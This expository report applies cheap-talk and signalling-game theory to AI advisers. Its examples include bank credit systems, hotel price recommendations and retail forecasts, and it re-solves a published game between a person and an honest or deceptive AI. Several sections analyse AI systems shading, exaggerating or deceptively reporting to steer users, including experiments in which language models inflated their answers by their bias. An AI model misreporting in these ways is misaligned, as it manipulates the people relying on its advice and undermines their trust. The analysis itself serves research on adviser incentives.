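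On the first turn, the system has to report honestly, and the manager doubles the odds to 8, which is a probability of 0.89. On the second turn, the system works backwards from the decision, as it did for the face-value user, and reports half the true odds. Her doubling brings them back to 4, so the bank gets the decision it wants. By the third turn, she has worked out that the system halves the odds. She now multiplies the reported odds by 4, doubling them once to recover the true odds and again to get what she wants. The system responds by dividing by 4, and so on.

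The decision keeps switching between 0.80 and 0.89 while the report keeps falling. If the manager knows how many times the system has adjusted, she can still recover the exact probability from the report, because applicants with different probabilities get different reports. On turn 6, for example, a report of 0.33 means a probability of 0.8, and a report of 0.53 means 0.9. Information is lost only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, where the system reports 0 for everyone except applicants who are certain to repay.

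In practice, the process would break down sooner. On a display that shows whole percentages, applicants at 0.8 and 0.9 both appear as 0% after the system's eleventh adjustment. The manager also has to keep count of the adjustments. If she sees 0.50 on turn 4 and thinks the system has adjusted three times instead of two, she will act on 0.94, which is too high even by her own standards.

The limit is also not an equilibrium. Xu and Dean describe the manager's rule there as almost a step function, in which she chooses 0 when the report is 0 and 1 otherwise. But a manager who knew that nearly every applicant gets a 0 would learn almost nothing from a 0, and would do better to rely on her general beliefs about applicants. Taking turns therefore never produces a stable pair of rules. To find one, Xu and Dean use a simultaneous game, in which each side's rule must be the best response to the other's.

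### Why exact reports cannot last

This game is easier to solve with a simpler disagreement. The state $m$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The bank wants a decision equal to $m$, and the manager wants $m+0.1$. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal. The decision, which might be the size of a loan, can go above 1.

Suppose every state had its own report and the manager knew the code. When she received the report for 0.8, she would choose 0.9. The bank would rather have 0.8, so its system would do better to send the report for 0.7. She would then have to reinterpret the reports, as in the alternating game. This happens whether the code is honest or shaded, because any code she can decode exactly lets her choose 0.1 more than the bank wants, which gives the system a reason to depart from it.

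An equilibrium can contain only a few different decisions, because they cannot be close together. Suppose two of them are $u$ and $v$, with $u < v$. The system will send the report that leads to $u$ only if the state is below their midpoint, and the report that leads to $v$ only if it is above. The manager knows this, and even if the state were at the midpoint, she would want a decision 0.1 higher. So $v$ must be at least 0.1 above the midpoint, which makes it at least 0.2 above $u$. Because the bank wants higher decisions in higher states, the states that lead to any one decision form an interval.

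Crawford and Sobel proved that all equilibria have this form under much more general assumptions about payoffs. The theorem was correct, but their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a corrigendum.

### Two intervals split at 0.7

With a disagreement of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. The system labels every state below 0.7 "low" and every state above it "high". States labeled "low" average 0.35, so the manager chooses 0.45 when she receives that label. Those labeled "high" average 0.85, so she chooses 0.95.

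At 0.7, both decisions are 0.25 away from what the bank wants, so either label serves the bank equally well. At 0.6 the lower decision is closer, and at 0.8 the higher one is, so mislabelling an applicant would never help the bank.

A split at 0.5 would not last, though it looks more natural. The manager would choose 0.35 and 0.85, whose midpoint is 0.6, so the system would start calling states between 0.5 and 0.6 "low". She would then raise her decisions to 0.4 and 0.9, and the system would move the boundary to 0.65, then 0.675, and so on towards 0.7. In this report's own calculation, the two sides adjust in turn as before, but with only two labels the process settles and the labels remain useful.

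With three labels, the system settles only after one label is no longer used. If the labels initially cover equal thirds of the range, both boundaries rise gradually, and on the seventh adjustment the upper one passes 1. After that, no applicant gets the top label, and the remaining boundary moves towards 0.7.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the boundaries for a disagreement of any size $a$:

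$$m_{i+1}=2m_i-m_{i-1}-4a$$

Each interval is therefore $4a$ shorter than the one below it. With $a=0.1$, three intervals would not fit on the scale, because the middle one would have to be longer than 0.4 and the bottom one longer than 0.8. The intervals shrink towards the top because the bank always wants a lower decision than the manager does, which gives the system an incentive to understate. A high report goes against that incentive, so it can be more precise.

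To calculate the manager's expected loss, note that the average squared error within an interval of length $L$ is $L^2/12$. Her loss is

$$0.7\times\frac{0.7^2}{12}+0.3\times\frac{0.3^2}{12}\approx 0.031$$

With no information, her expected loss would be $1/12$, or 0.083. The bank's loss is 0.01 higher in each case, because her decisions are on average 0.1 above what it wants. If the system reported honestly and she believed it, she would lose nothing and the bank would lose only 0.01, compared with 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium. The bank would therefore gain if it could bind its system to honesty.

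Larger disagreements allow fewer intervals. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives $2aN(N-1)<1$ as the condition for $N$ intervals to be possible. The losses in the table were calculated for this report, and the typical error is again the square root of the average squared error.

| Disagreement | Most intervals possible | Manager's expected loss | Typical error |
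|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 |

Small disagreements lead to surprisingly large errors. If the manager wants 0.01 more than the bank, her typical error is about six times as large as the disagreement.

Dean points out that the names of football teams would work just as well as labels like "low" and "high". In the equilibrium Xu and Dean describe, the system reports a random number from the interval that contains the state. A manager could therefore see a precise-looking 0.43 and be right to read it only as "below 0.7".

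### Babbling, and which equilibrium to expect

When the disagreement reaches 0.25, only one interval is left, so the reports carry no information. The manager ignores them and always chooses 0.75, the average state plus 0.25. Economists call this equilibrium babbling. It also exists when the disagreement is smaller, so the theory does not guarantee that the manager and the system will reach a more informative equilibrium.

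Before the state is known, both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium, which Crawford and Sobel give as a reason to expect it. Once the adviser knows the state, it may prefer a less informative one. With a disagreement of 0.1, for example, the manager always chooses 0.6 under babbling. If the state is 0.6, that is the choice the bank wants, but in the two-interval equilibrium the manager chooses 0.45.

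Another argument for the informative equilibrium uses a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, described in Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*. The test rejects an equilibrium if the adviser in the most extreme state, which is 1 in this example, would rather reveal it. Babbling fails because the manager chooses 0.6, but would choose 1.1, much closer to what the bank wants, if the system could convince her that the state was 1. The two-interval equilibrium passes because she already chooses 0.95 in that state, so the bank would gain nothing by convincing her. But another equally well-known test, neologism-proofness, rejects every equilibrium in games like this one whenever an informative equilibrium exists, so I would not put much weight on either test.

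The interval result needs a further qualification for the manager who doubles the odds. She and the bank agree completely about applicants who are certain to repay or certain to default, and they nearly agree about applicants who are almost certain to do either. Xu and Dean therefore apply the result only to applicants far enough from both extremes for the disagreement to be substantial. Closer to the extremes, the limit on the number of intervals may not hold.

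### How far people and language models go

The turns of the alternating game closely resemble the steps in level-$k$, a model that experimenters use to describe how real people reason. In the version that Cai and Wang applied to cheap talk, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender shades its message for a receiver who believes everything, a level-1 receiver decodes that shading, and so on. Unlike in the alternating game, each player works through these steps mentally before sending or reading anything.

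Blume, Lai and Lim describe Cai and Wang's experiment, in which senders saw a number from 1 to 9 and wanted receivers to choose a higher one. Senders revealed information even when the disagreement was so large that babbling was the only equilibrium. Three quarters of participants fitted one of the model's types, and few were at level 0. Most of the classified senders were at level 1 or 2, while receivers were mostly at level 2 or responded optimally to senders' actual behavior. A level-2 sender reports 9 whatever the true number is, and 9 was by far the most common message.

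Information may survive, then, because people stop reasoning after a step or two, or because they dislike lying. To separate these explanations, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, put participants in teams of two that exchanged opinions on how to play, which showed what each person expected the other side to do. When senders told the truth in the game with private information, it was mostly the best response to what they expected of receivers. The same people's honesty in a task with no receiver did little to predict whether they told the truth in the game. This favours limited reasoning over a taste for honesty, at least in this game.

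If communication depends on mistaken expectations, it should decline as people gain experience. The evidence in Blume, Lai and Lim's survey is mixed. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon, two senders with private biases advised one receiver over 24 or 32 rounds, and their exaggeration grew until communication broke down. But in an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, a pattern of communication that revealed more than any equilibrium allows persisted into the last five of 40 rounds. Perhaps the senders in the first experiment had more reason to escalate their exaggeration because they were competing with each other.

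Language models also stop early. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models the state, their own bias and the payoff rule, and asked each to send a message to a receiver. The models wanted a decision up to 0.12 higher than the receiver did. They did not use intervals. They mostly reported the state plus their bias, which is the system's first shading move in the alternating game. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they reported were within 0.002 of that sum. (The pooled figures leave out one model that often broke the required format.)

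A user who took the advice at face value would be moved by the full amount of the bias. A user who had seen enough past cases could subtract the bias and recover the true state, so the model would gain nothing from exaggerating. The four models built for step-by-step reasoning did better when they were told how many intervals the equilibrium has, naming a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. They evidently had some of the ability but seldom used it without being prompted.

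Those models answered single prompts and were not trained on the receiver's responses. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses an adviser that does learn from such responses, by reinforcement, when the receiver is sophisticated but thinks only about the current round. It proves that when the two sides' aims differ, they never learn an equilibrium or develop a stable language. Payoffs can still be higher than in the best equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that an informative code will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. The two results are compatible because communication need not stop when a code breaks down. A user in this position may get useful advice for long stretches but will have to keep relearning what the reports mean.

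### When the bias is misreading

The timid manager from the previous section wants exactly what the bank wants, but she takes the square root of the odds she reads. She would treat an honest 0.80 as 0.67, so the system reports 0.94 to bring her to 0.80. Xu and Dean do not analyse what happens when she finds out that the reports are shaded, since their strategic user no longer misreads anything. The figures below are this report's own calculations from their formula.

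If she understands both her own error and the shading, nothing need be lost. She can leave the system's correction in place and respond as she always has. Alternatively, the bank can return to honest reports and she can correct her own reading. Both arrangements are equilibria, and both lead to 0.80. Things go wrong only if both of them correct the error, or neither does:

| | She responds as before | She corrects her own reading |
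|---|---|---|
| Honest report, 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Shaded report, 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

This is a coordination problem, and the bank can solve it by telling her which arrangement is in force. She has no reason to doubt the message if she knows that their aims agree. Even without a shared language, people can often solve such problems by trial and error. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment in which senders and receivers had identical payoffs but only two meaningless symbols to communicate with. They succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, which is no better than chance, and 95% of the time in the twentieth. Both senders and receivers could see which symbols senders had used for which states in earlier rounds. In a harder experiment, with three states and no such history, only three of ten groups arrived at a complete code.

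The outcome is worse if she decodes the shading but remains unaware of her own error. She learns from the repayment records that a report of 0.94 stands for 0.80. She then underweights 0.80, as she does any probability, and acts on 0.67 again. To get her to act on 0.80 again, the system must raise the report to about 0.996. If she decodes that as well, the next report is 0.99998.

This spiral resembles the one with the lenient manager but runs much faster, because each adjustment squares the reported odds instead of halving them. On a display with whole percentages, applicants at 0.8 and 0.9 both appear as 100% after the second adjustment, whereas with the lenient manager they did not show the same figure until the eleventh. The reports also pile up at both ends of the scale instead of one, since probabilities above one half rise towards 1 and those below it fall towards 0. In the limit,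 the manager learns only whether an applicant is more likely to repay than to default.

Decoding helps the lenient manager, because it moves her decision from 0.80 to the 0.89 she prefers. But it hurts the timid manager by her own standards, because it moves her from the right decision back to the wrong one. She would be better off if she didn't know that the system shades its advice, or if she recognized her own bias.

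Which of these she learns depends on the records she sees. She can discover the shading by comparing the reports with repayments, and her own error by comparing her estimates with repayments, provided that she made those estimates when the reports were honest. Showing her only the first comparison may start the spiral, so the bank should show her both.

The second comparison also helps her judge the bank's motives. A bank that wanted to lend more than she did would inflate repayment probabilities too, and might say it was correcting for her timidity. If the applicants she rated at 0.67 in the honest period repaid 80% of the time, she has good reason to accept the correction. If they repaid 67% of the time, her estimates were accurate, and she has good reason to discount the reports.

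## Exaggerated recommendations and users who discount them

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied users' reluctance to make the effort of acting on advice (inertia) in nine hotels that buy price recommendations from a software company. *Management Science* published the final version in January 2026, but the figures below come from the manuscript it accepted in December 2023.

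Most of the hotels are in resorts. They are family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spend a small part of the week on pricing. An algorithm recommends a price for every combination of room and arrival date. The manager can accept it with one click, open another screen and type in her own price, or keep the old price. The company charges a fixed fee, but it attracts customers by advertising how much its clients' revenue has grown, so it wants the hotels to charge profitable prices, as the managers do. But changing a price takes effort only for the manager, so the company would like her to change prices more often than she finds worthwhile.

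### Why honest recommendations do not last

A simplified version of the model, with numbers chosen for this report, shows how this leads to exaggeration. Suppose the best price for a room is 10% above the current one, and the loss from a wrong price is the square of the error in percentage points. Keeping the current price then gives a loss of 100. The manager has no information of her own and can only follow the recommendation or keep the current price.

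If she trusts the system and it reports 10, she will copy the price whenever the effort costs her less than 100. If it reports 12 instead, she will think doing nothing would lose 144, so she will also copy the price on busier days, when the effort costs her between 100 and 144. The copied price will be 2 points too high, which loses the company only 4. Each extra price change therefore saves the company 96, while each change she would have made anyway now costs it 4. The company gains from the exaggeration if it produces more than one extra change for every 24 she would have made anyway.

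This advantage disappears once she knows that the system multiplies every change by 1.2. She reads 12 as 10 and again expects to lose 100 by doing nothing. She also knows that copying 12 would leave an error of 2, so she copies it only if the effort costs less than 96. She therefore acts less often than she would on honest reports that she trusted, and the prices she copies are wrong. The company cannot fix this by quietly returning to honest reports, because she would read an honest 10 as 8.3 and copy it only if the effort cost less than 67.

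Copying also prevents the exaggeration from growing forever, which happened when the bank and the lenient manager took turns. Raising the report from 10 to 11 increases the loss on a copied price from 0 to 1, but raising it from 12 to 13 increases the loss from 4 to 9. In equilibrium, the factor is just large enough that exaggerating a little more would gain too little attention to justify the extra error in copied prices.

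### Copying or pricing by hand

In the full model, the manager has information that the algorithm lacks. The best price change is $x+y+z$, and the algorithm has only the value of $x$. It recommends $r=x/\lambda$, which exaggerates $x$ when $\lambda$ is below 1.

The manager sees the recommendation and knows how busy she is. She can leave the price alone or spend attention thinking about the room. If she thinks about it, some relevant fact $y$ comes to mind, such as the hotel's chef being on leave. She can then copy the recommendation, or make a further effort to work out the remaining part, $z$, and set the price by hand. In equilibrium, her beliefs about the factor are correct, so the price change she enters by hand, $\lambda r+y+z$, is exactly right.

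With a factor of 1.2, a needed price rise of 10 appears on her screen as 12. If she prices by hand and has nothing to add, she divides by 1.2 and enters 10. If she copies the recommendation, the price goes up by 12. She knows this is too much, but correcting it would take more effort than the error is worth.

### What the managers did

The data contain almost 6 million daily observations over about 14 months. Most of the analysis uses the one-third of observations in which the manager's last price matched the recommendation at the time, so that any later gap between the price and the recommendation reflects new information.

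Managers changed a given price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week. Their working habits also suggest that they fit pricing around other tasks. One manager made almost half of all price changes on Tuesdays and Saturdays, although the recommendations followed no such pattern. Copying recommendations seems to be quicker than setting prices by hand. Managers changed 118 prices on average on days when they copied at least a full week of recommendations for some type of room, and 73 on other days.

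Managers were more likely to respond to larger recommended changes. The chance that they set a new price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. When they changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, rising to 95% when the recommended change exceeded 10%.

This last figure is hard to explain with most models of advice, in which users are warier of extreme recommendations. The hotel model can explain it because only managers with time to spare notice a small recommended change, and they also have time to set the price themselves. Busy managers notice large changes too, but only have time to copy them.

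When managers set prices by hand, they changed them by an average of only 0.72% for each recommended change of 1%. They responded almost identically to recommended increases and decreases, and recommended prices were about equal to actual prices on average. This supports the assumption that the two sides share an aim, because a company that wanted higher prices, perhaps to help hotels collude, would have recommended mainly increases.

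### From 0.72 to a factor of 1.2

The simplest way to estimate the exaggeration is to assume that managers undo it completely when they price by hand. If they turn each recommended 1% into 0.72%, the exaggeration factor is 1/0.72, or about 1.39. But managers choose when to price by hand, which distorts the average.

Suppose the algorithm's information calls for a rise of 10 and it reports 12. The manager believes the best rise is $10+y$, where $y$ reflects her own information about the room. If she copies the 12 whenever it is within 5 points of what she thinks best, she will price by hand only when $y$ is below −3 or above 7. Small values of $y$ are more common than large ones, so most of the rises she sets by hand will come from cases where $y$ is below −3, and their average will be below 10. In the hotel data, a recommended rise of 12 goes with an average hand-set rise of about 8.6. Dividing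 12 by 8.6 gives about 1.4, even if every manager has correctly divided the recommendation by 1.2.

To separate the two effects, Garcia and colleagues looked for effort costs and amounts of information that would make the model reproduce seven features of the data, such as how often managers copied. They also required that the company could not gain by secretly changing its factor. For all nine hotels together, they estimate a factor of 1.2. They report a range of 1.05 to 1.5 across individual hotels, but the values of $\lambda$ they list for each hotel imply 1.08 to 1.67.

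The model uses the same factor for every recommendation. The company could do slightly better by exaggerating the largest changes less, because managers would probably look at those prices anyway. But even for the top 1% of changes, this would reduce the company's expected loss by only about 0.5%, so the simplification seems harmless.

### Do the managers really know the factor?

Garcia and colleagues observed recommendations, prices and bookings, but not the algorithm, the best price for any room, or the managers' beliefs. They used the managers' responses to infer how much the algorithm exaggerates, assuming that managers know the exaggeration factor and correct for it.

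A manager who discounted honest recommendations by mistake could produce a similar pattern. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* notes that people in many experiments moved only part of the way from their own judgment towards advice, and that the advisers were usually not strategic.

The recommendations could also be too extreme by mistake. A company with a noisy estimate of the best price should move that estimate part of the way back towards the current price. If it skipped this step, the changes it recommended would be too large on average. Garcia and colleagues consider this unlikely because managers copy the recommendations so often that the mistake would be expensive. To allow for an unsophisticated company, they also re-estimated the model without requiring the company's factor to be its best choice. The estimated exaggeration was somewhat smaller, but hotels with high factors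 in the original estimates still tended to have high factors in the new ones.

They also considered whether the managers might have all the algorithm's information and more. In that case, the algorithm should adopt a manager's price as soon as she overrules it. It changed its recommendation right after 83% of these overrides, but adopted her price in only 13% of those cases.

The evidence for inertia is therefore stronger than the evidence for strategic exaggeration. Researchers can see in the data that prices stay the same while recommendations change, but the factor of 1.2 depends on what managers believe. Garcia and colleagues suggest measuring exaggeration directly in a setting where the right decision becomes known afterwards.

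### Letting the algorithm set the price

If inertia causes the conflict, the company and the hotel could remove the conflict by letting the algorithm set prices. Exaggeration would then serve no purpose, but the hotel would lose the benefit of any information only the manager has. Garcia and colleagues used their model to estimate the result. The table shows their estimates for three of the nine hotels, scaled so that the expected loss from never changing a price is 100.

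| Hotel | Estimated factor | Manager decides | Algorithm sets exaggerated prices | Algorithm sets honest prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.16 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| G | 1.40 | 98.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| H | 1.67 | 99.8 | 92.4 | 90.9 |

The column for the manager includes the cost of her effort. Even without that cost, the existing arrangement does only 1% to 3% better than never changing a price. Full delegation would reduce the loss by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. These percentages equal the share of variation in the best price that the algorithm can predict, because a delegated algorithm uses all of its own information and none of the manager's. At hotel A, the manager could in principle find out the other 96%, but she seldom has time.

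Garcia and colleagues attribute about 80% of the gain from delegation to more frequent price changes, 10% to the end of exaggeration and 10% to easier processing of information. The share for exaggeration may be too low. At hotel H, the system would turn a needed change of 10 into 16.7, an error of 6.7, but the loss in the table corresponds to an error of only 4. With the larger error, the average share across the nine hotels is about 15% by this report's calculation. On either estimate, exaggeration causes much less of the loss than infrequent price changes.

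Loss in the model is how far prices are from the best ones. Garcia and colleagues did not estimate how much money a given error costs a hotel, so a 36% smaller loss does not mean 36% more profit. The result also comes from a simulation, since none of the hotels handed over its pricing.

*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* describes a field experiment at an aluminium retailer, in which salespeople saw prices from a model trained on their own past decisions. Profits on those quotes rose by 11%. The model would have done better than the salespeople in most cases, but they earned more on unusual or complex quotes, which suggests giving the algorithm only the routine ones. Some pricing companies already divide the work similarly. Their algorithms change prices automatically within an agreed range, and a person has to approve anything outside it. That would suit the hotels, where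 managers mostly ignore small changes and look at large ones. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices and people can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes an experiment there that blocked overrides when a forecast of profit margins predicted they would do badly.

Firms may keep managers in charge because people prefer it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a laboratory pricing game handed pricing to an algorithm more often when they could override it. Garcia and colleagues add that an adviser largely escapes blame for bad prices as long as the manager makes the final decision.

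*On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, the University of Salzburg's summary of the hotel study, suggests that the same bias is likely to be common wherever users have an easy default, including in medicine and the courts. The incentive to exaggerate would exist there, but a judge may also want a different outcome than the adviser does, and the hotel estimates cannot show how large the exaggeration would then be.

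### When only some users take reports at face value

A hotel manager who copies a recommendation acts like a user who takes it at face value, even though she knows to discount it. Users who do take recommendations at face value can limit exaggeration in the same way when they share an adviser with sophisticated users. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses an adviser that sends one report to such a mixed audience and whose objective depends on the average response.

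Suppose a retail chain's system forecasts demand for its shop managers. The true forecast is 800 units, and each manager wants to stock exactly that many. Head office would like them to stock 20 more. If $x$ is the state, $b$ the difference in aims and $\alpha$ the share of face-value users, the equilibrium report is

$$m=x+\frac{b}{\alpha}$$

| Face-value users | Report | They stock | Sophisticated users stock | Average |
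|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 820 | 820 | – | 820 |
| 50% | 840 | 840 | 800 | 820 |
| 25% | 880 | 880 | 800 | 820 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 820 |

The sophisticated managers know the rule, so they subtract the exaggeration and recover the true forecast. If the difference in aims were the same but no managers took reports at face value, they would learn only which interval contains the true forecast. Head office doesn't exaggerate further because the average stock is already what it wants. For example, in the second row, a report of 850 would lead face-value managers to stock 850 and sophisticated ones 810, for an average of 830.

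The exaggeration is smaller when more users are naive, because each naive user then has to move less for the average to reach 820. Kartik and colleagues point out that the adviser has no reason to give up its bias because, unlike in ordinary cheap talk, it gets its preferred average and only the users who take its recommendations at face value are worse off. They argue that this could justify rules that separate advisers from the businesses that profit from biased advice.

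Financial markets provide evidence of such a mixed audience. Analysts tend to recommend stocks too favourably, especially if their employer helped to sell the shares. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders did not react to "buy" recommendations and sold in response to "hold", while small traders bought on "buy" and did nothing on "hold". Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst had this conflict of interest, but small traders made no distinction, and their portfolios did worse as a result.

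*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) shows that the formula also applies when an adviser faces a single user and doesn't know which type she is. The adviser then can't get what it wants from either type. If the chance that she is naive is 10%, a report of 1,000 leads her to stock 180 more than head office wants if she is naive, and 20 fewer if she is sophisticated. Raising the report slightly would help if she is sophisticated, which is nine times as likely, but would hurt nine times as much if she is naive. The two effects cancel out, so the adviser has no reason to change its report.

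A penalty for misreporting can have the same effect as a naive user. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik finds that an adviser with such a penalty almost always inflates its reports, and that it gives the same report for some of the highest states. An AI system that loses reward in training when its output is inaccurate would be in a similar position.

All this requires room to exaggerate. If demand can never exceed 1,000 units, the system cannot credibly report 1,040. Ottaviani and Squintani construct an equilibrium for this case in which reports reveal low forecasts exactly but show only the range in which a high forecast falls. By their formula, if half the shop managers are naive and all forecasts from 0 to 1,000 are equally likely, sophisticated managers can recover every forecast up to 952. If a quarter are naive, the limit falls to 920.

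Teaching some users to see through exaggeration can therefore harm the others. Those who remain naive face larger exaggerations, and those who were already sophisticated learn the exact state less often. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the adviser's bias is safer than educating its audience. But their warning depends on which equilibrium the two sides reach. They prove that when the share of naive users is small enough, the interval equilibria of ordinary cheap talk can still exist, although these require sophisticated users to interpret unexpected reports in rather implausible ways.

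The models also assume that everyone gets the same report or that the adviser cannot tell the types apart. An AI adviser that learned from past decisions which users take it at face value could send those users a separate report. In the retail example, it would tell them 820, which is closer to the truth than anything they would hear in a mixed audience. The sophisticated users would lose the protection that the others had given them and would again learn only an interval.

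## An equilibrium in which the user distrusts raw output

In most of the models so far, users discount reports because the adviser shades them. In *Bias Mitigation via Compensation*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) describe a user who distrusts an adviser for passing on its data without comment. They use a small game between a person and an AI system that may be honest or deceptive. In their reported equilibrium, the user concludes from plain data that the system is almost certainly deceptive. Their solution contains an error, but a small change to the example makes this kind of distrust a genuine equilibrium.

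### An honest or a deceptive AI

The AI knows whether it is honest or deceptive, but the user doesn't. It sends her either the data alone or the data with a recommendation, and she then chooses one of two responses. Swaminathan and Danks do not say what the responses stand for, but the first always gives her a higher payoff if the AI is honest, and the second always does if it is deceptive. The first therefore amounts to trusting the AI and the second to doubting it.

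The payoffs below can be read off their equations. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair, and the user's second.

| | User trusts | User doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest AI sends data | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0 |
| Honest AI recommends | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Deceptive AI sends data | 1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Deceptive AI recommends | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6 |

The payoffs depend directly on what the AI sends, so this is not cheap talk but part of the broader class that economists call signalling games. For example, trusting an honest AI's data gives the user 2, while trusting the same AI's recommendation gives her only 0.3. In the standard example of a signalling game, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces to Michael Spence, a worker gets an education to show employers that she is able. Oddly, both AIs earn more when the user doubts their recommendations than when she trusts them, and Swaminathan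 and Danks give no reason for this.

Let $r$ be the probability that an AI is honest, given that it has sent only data. The user's expected payoff is $2r+0.3(1-r)$ if she trusts the data and $0.4(1-r)$ if she doubts it. These are equal at $r=1/21$, so she should trust the data unless she is at least 95% sure that the AI is deceptive. The threshold is low because doubting an honest AI lowers her payoff by 2, whereas trusting a deceptive one lowers it by only 0.1. The same calculation for a recommendation gives a threshold of 2/3.

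She also needs to know how common each type is. Swaminathan and Danks mention a deception probability of 0.4, and their results fit a population in which 60% of AIs are honest and 40% deceptive.

### The published solution

In the solution that Swaminathan and Danks give, both sides randomise. An AI will do this only if data and recommendations earn it the same amount. If $x$ is the probability that the user trusts data and $y$ the probability that she trusts a recommendation, this requires

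$$\text{honest: } 0.5+1.5x=0.7-0.1y$$
$$\text{deceptive: } 0.2+0.8x=0.7-0.3y$$

The solution is $x=1/37$ and $y=59/37$. The user will randomise only if her beliefs are exactly at her two thresholds, so an AI that sends data must be honest with probability 1/21, and one that recommends with probability 2/3. From these beliefs, Swaminathan and Danks work out that the honest AI recommends 117 times out of 118 and the deceptive one 44 times out of 59. (The exact figures are 116 out of 117 and 29 out of 39.)

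The paper calls this a stable equilibrium in which the user distrusts an AI that simply provides data. It raises the concern that she might come to question the AI consciously, and that the resulting loss of trust would undermine the AI's value. It also describes the result as somewhat reassuring, since both types of AI mostly choose to help with a recommendation.

But 59/37 is about 1.59, and the probability that the user trusts a recommendation cannot exceed 1. The equations also imply that the deceptive AI earns 0.22 from recommending, although the table shows that it always earns at least 0.4 from doing so.

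The solution still fails if $y$ takes its nearest possible value. Suppose the user trusts every recommendation and still trusts data with probability 1/37. The honest AI then earns 0.54 from sending data and 0.60 from recommending, and the deceptive AI earns 0.22 and 0.40. Both would always recommend, so there would be no senders of data for the figure of 1/21 to describe.

### Two equilibria in the original game

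The solutions from here on are this report's own. In one equilibrium, both types of AI send data and the user trusts it. Trusting is her best response because 60% of the AIs that send data are honest, and she needs only 1 in 21 to be. The honest AI gets a payoff of 2 and the deceptive one gets 1, while neither could get more than 0.7 by recommending. The user's expected payoff is $0.6\times 2+0.4\times 0.3=1.32$. This equilibrium would exist even if 95% of AIs were deceptive.

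In the other equilibrium, both types of AI always send recommendations. The user doubts them because the 60% chance that the AI is honest is below the threshold of 2/3. Each type earns 0.7, and the user earns 0.36. If she trusts data with probability $x$, the honest AI would earn $0.5+1.5x$ by switching to data, so $x$ must be at most 2/15 to keep it from switching. Doubting data that often makes sense only if she believes that an AI that sends data has at most a 1/21 chance of being honest.

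There are no other equilibria, apart from small variations in how the user would respond to the message that nobody sends. The deceptive AI can always earn 0.4 by recommending, so it will send data only if the user trusts data at least a quarter of the time. At that level of trust, the honest AI earns at least 0.875 from data, more than it could from any recommendation. So if the deceptive AI ever sends data, the honest AI always does, and at least 60% of the data comes from honest AIs. In that case, or if only honest AIs send data, the user should trust data completely, and then both types will always send it.

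This also contradicts Swaminathan and Danks's more general claim that the game has a semi-separating equilibrium if the AI and the user sometimes prefer different responses. In such an equilibrium, the user learns something, but not everything, about the AI's type from its messages. In their example, a deceptive AI that sends data wants the user to trust it, while she would rather doubt it. But the two types behave identically in both equilibria, so she learns nothing about the AI's type from its messages.

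### Beliefs about a message that nobody sends

In the equilibrium where both types of AI recommend, neither ever sends data alone, so the user's distrust of data does not rest on experience and Bayes' rule cannot correct it. Her distrust is an off-path belief, which is a belief about a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. Sobel explains that signalling games have many equilibria because the basic definition of equilibrium does not restrict how the receiver responds to such messages. Economists have therefore proposed tests of which off-path beliefs are reasonable.

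The best-known test is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of MIT slides, explains it as a speech in which the sender claims to be a type that could gain from the message, since no other type would have a reason to send it. The user rules out any type that would lose by sending the unexpected message even if she gave the most favourable response she reasonably could. The equilibrium fails if some type would then be sure to gain by sending it.

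In the AI game, both types of AI earn 0.7 by recommending. If the user trusted data, the honest AI would earn 2 by sending it and the deceptive AI would earn 1. Since both could gain, she cannot rule out either type when she sees data. The equilibrium therefore passes the test, because she may keep believing that only a deceptive AI would send data.

A stricter test, called D1, compares the ranges of user responses that would tempt each type to deviate. The honest AI gains from sending data if the user trusts it with a probability above 2/15, or about 13%. The deceptive AI gains only if that probability is above 62.5%. Any probability that would tempt the deceptive AI would therefore also tempt the honest one, but a probability of 30%, for example, would tempt only the honest one. Under D1, the user must conclude that an AI that unexpectedly sends data is honest. She will then trust it, so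 both types will switch to sending data, and the equilibrium fails the test.

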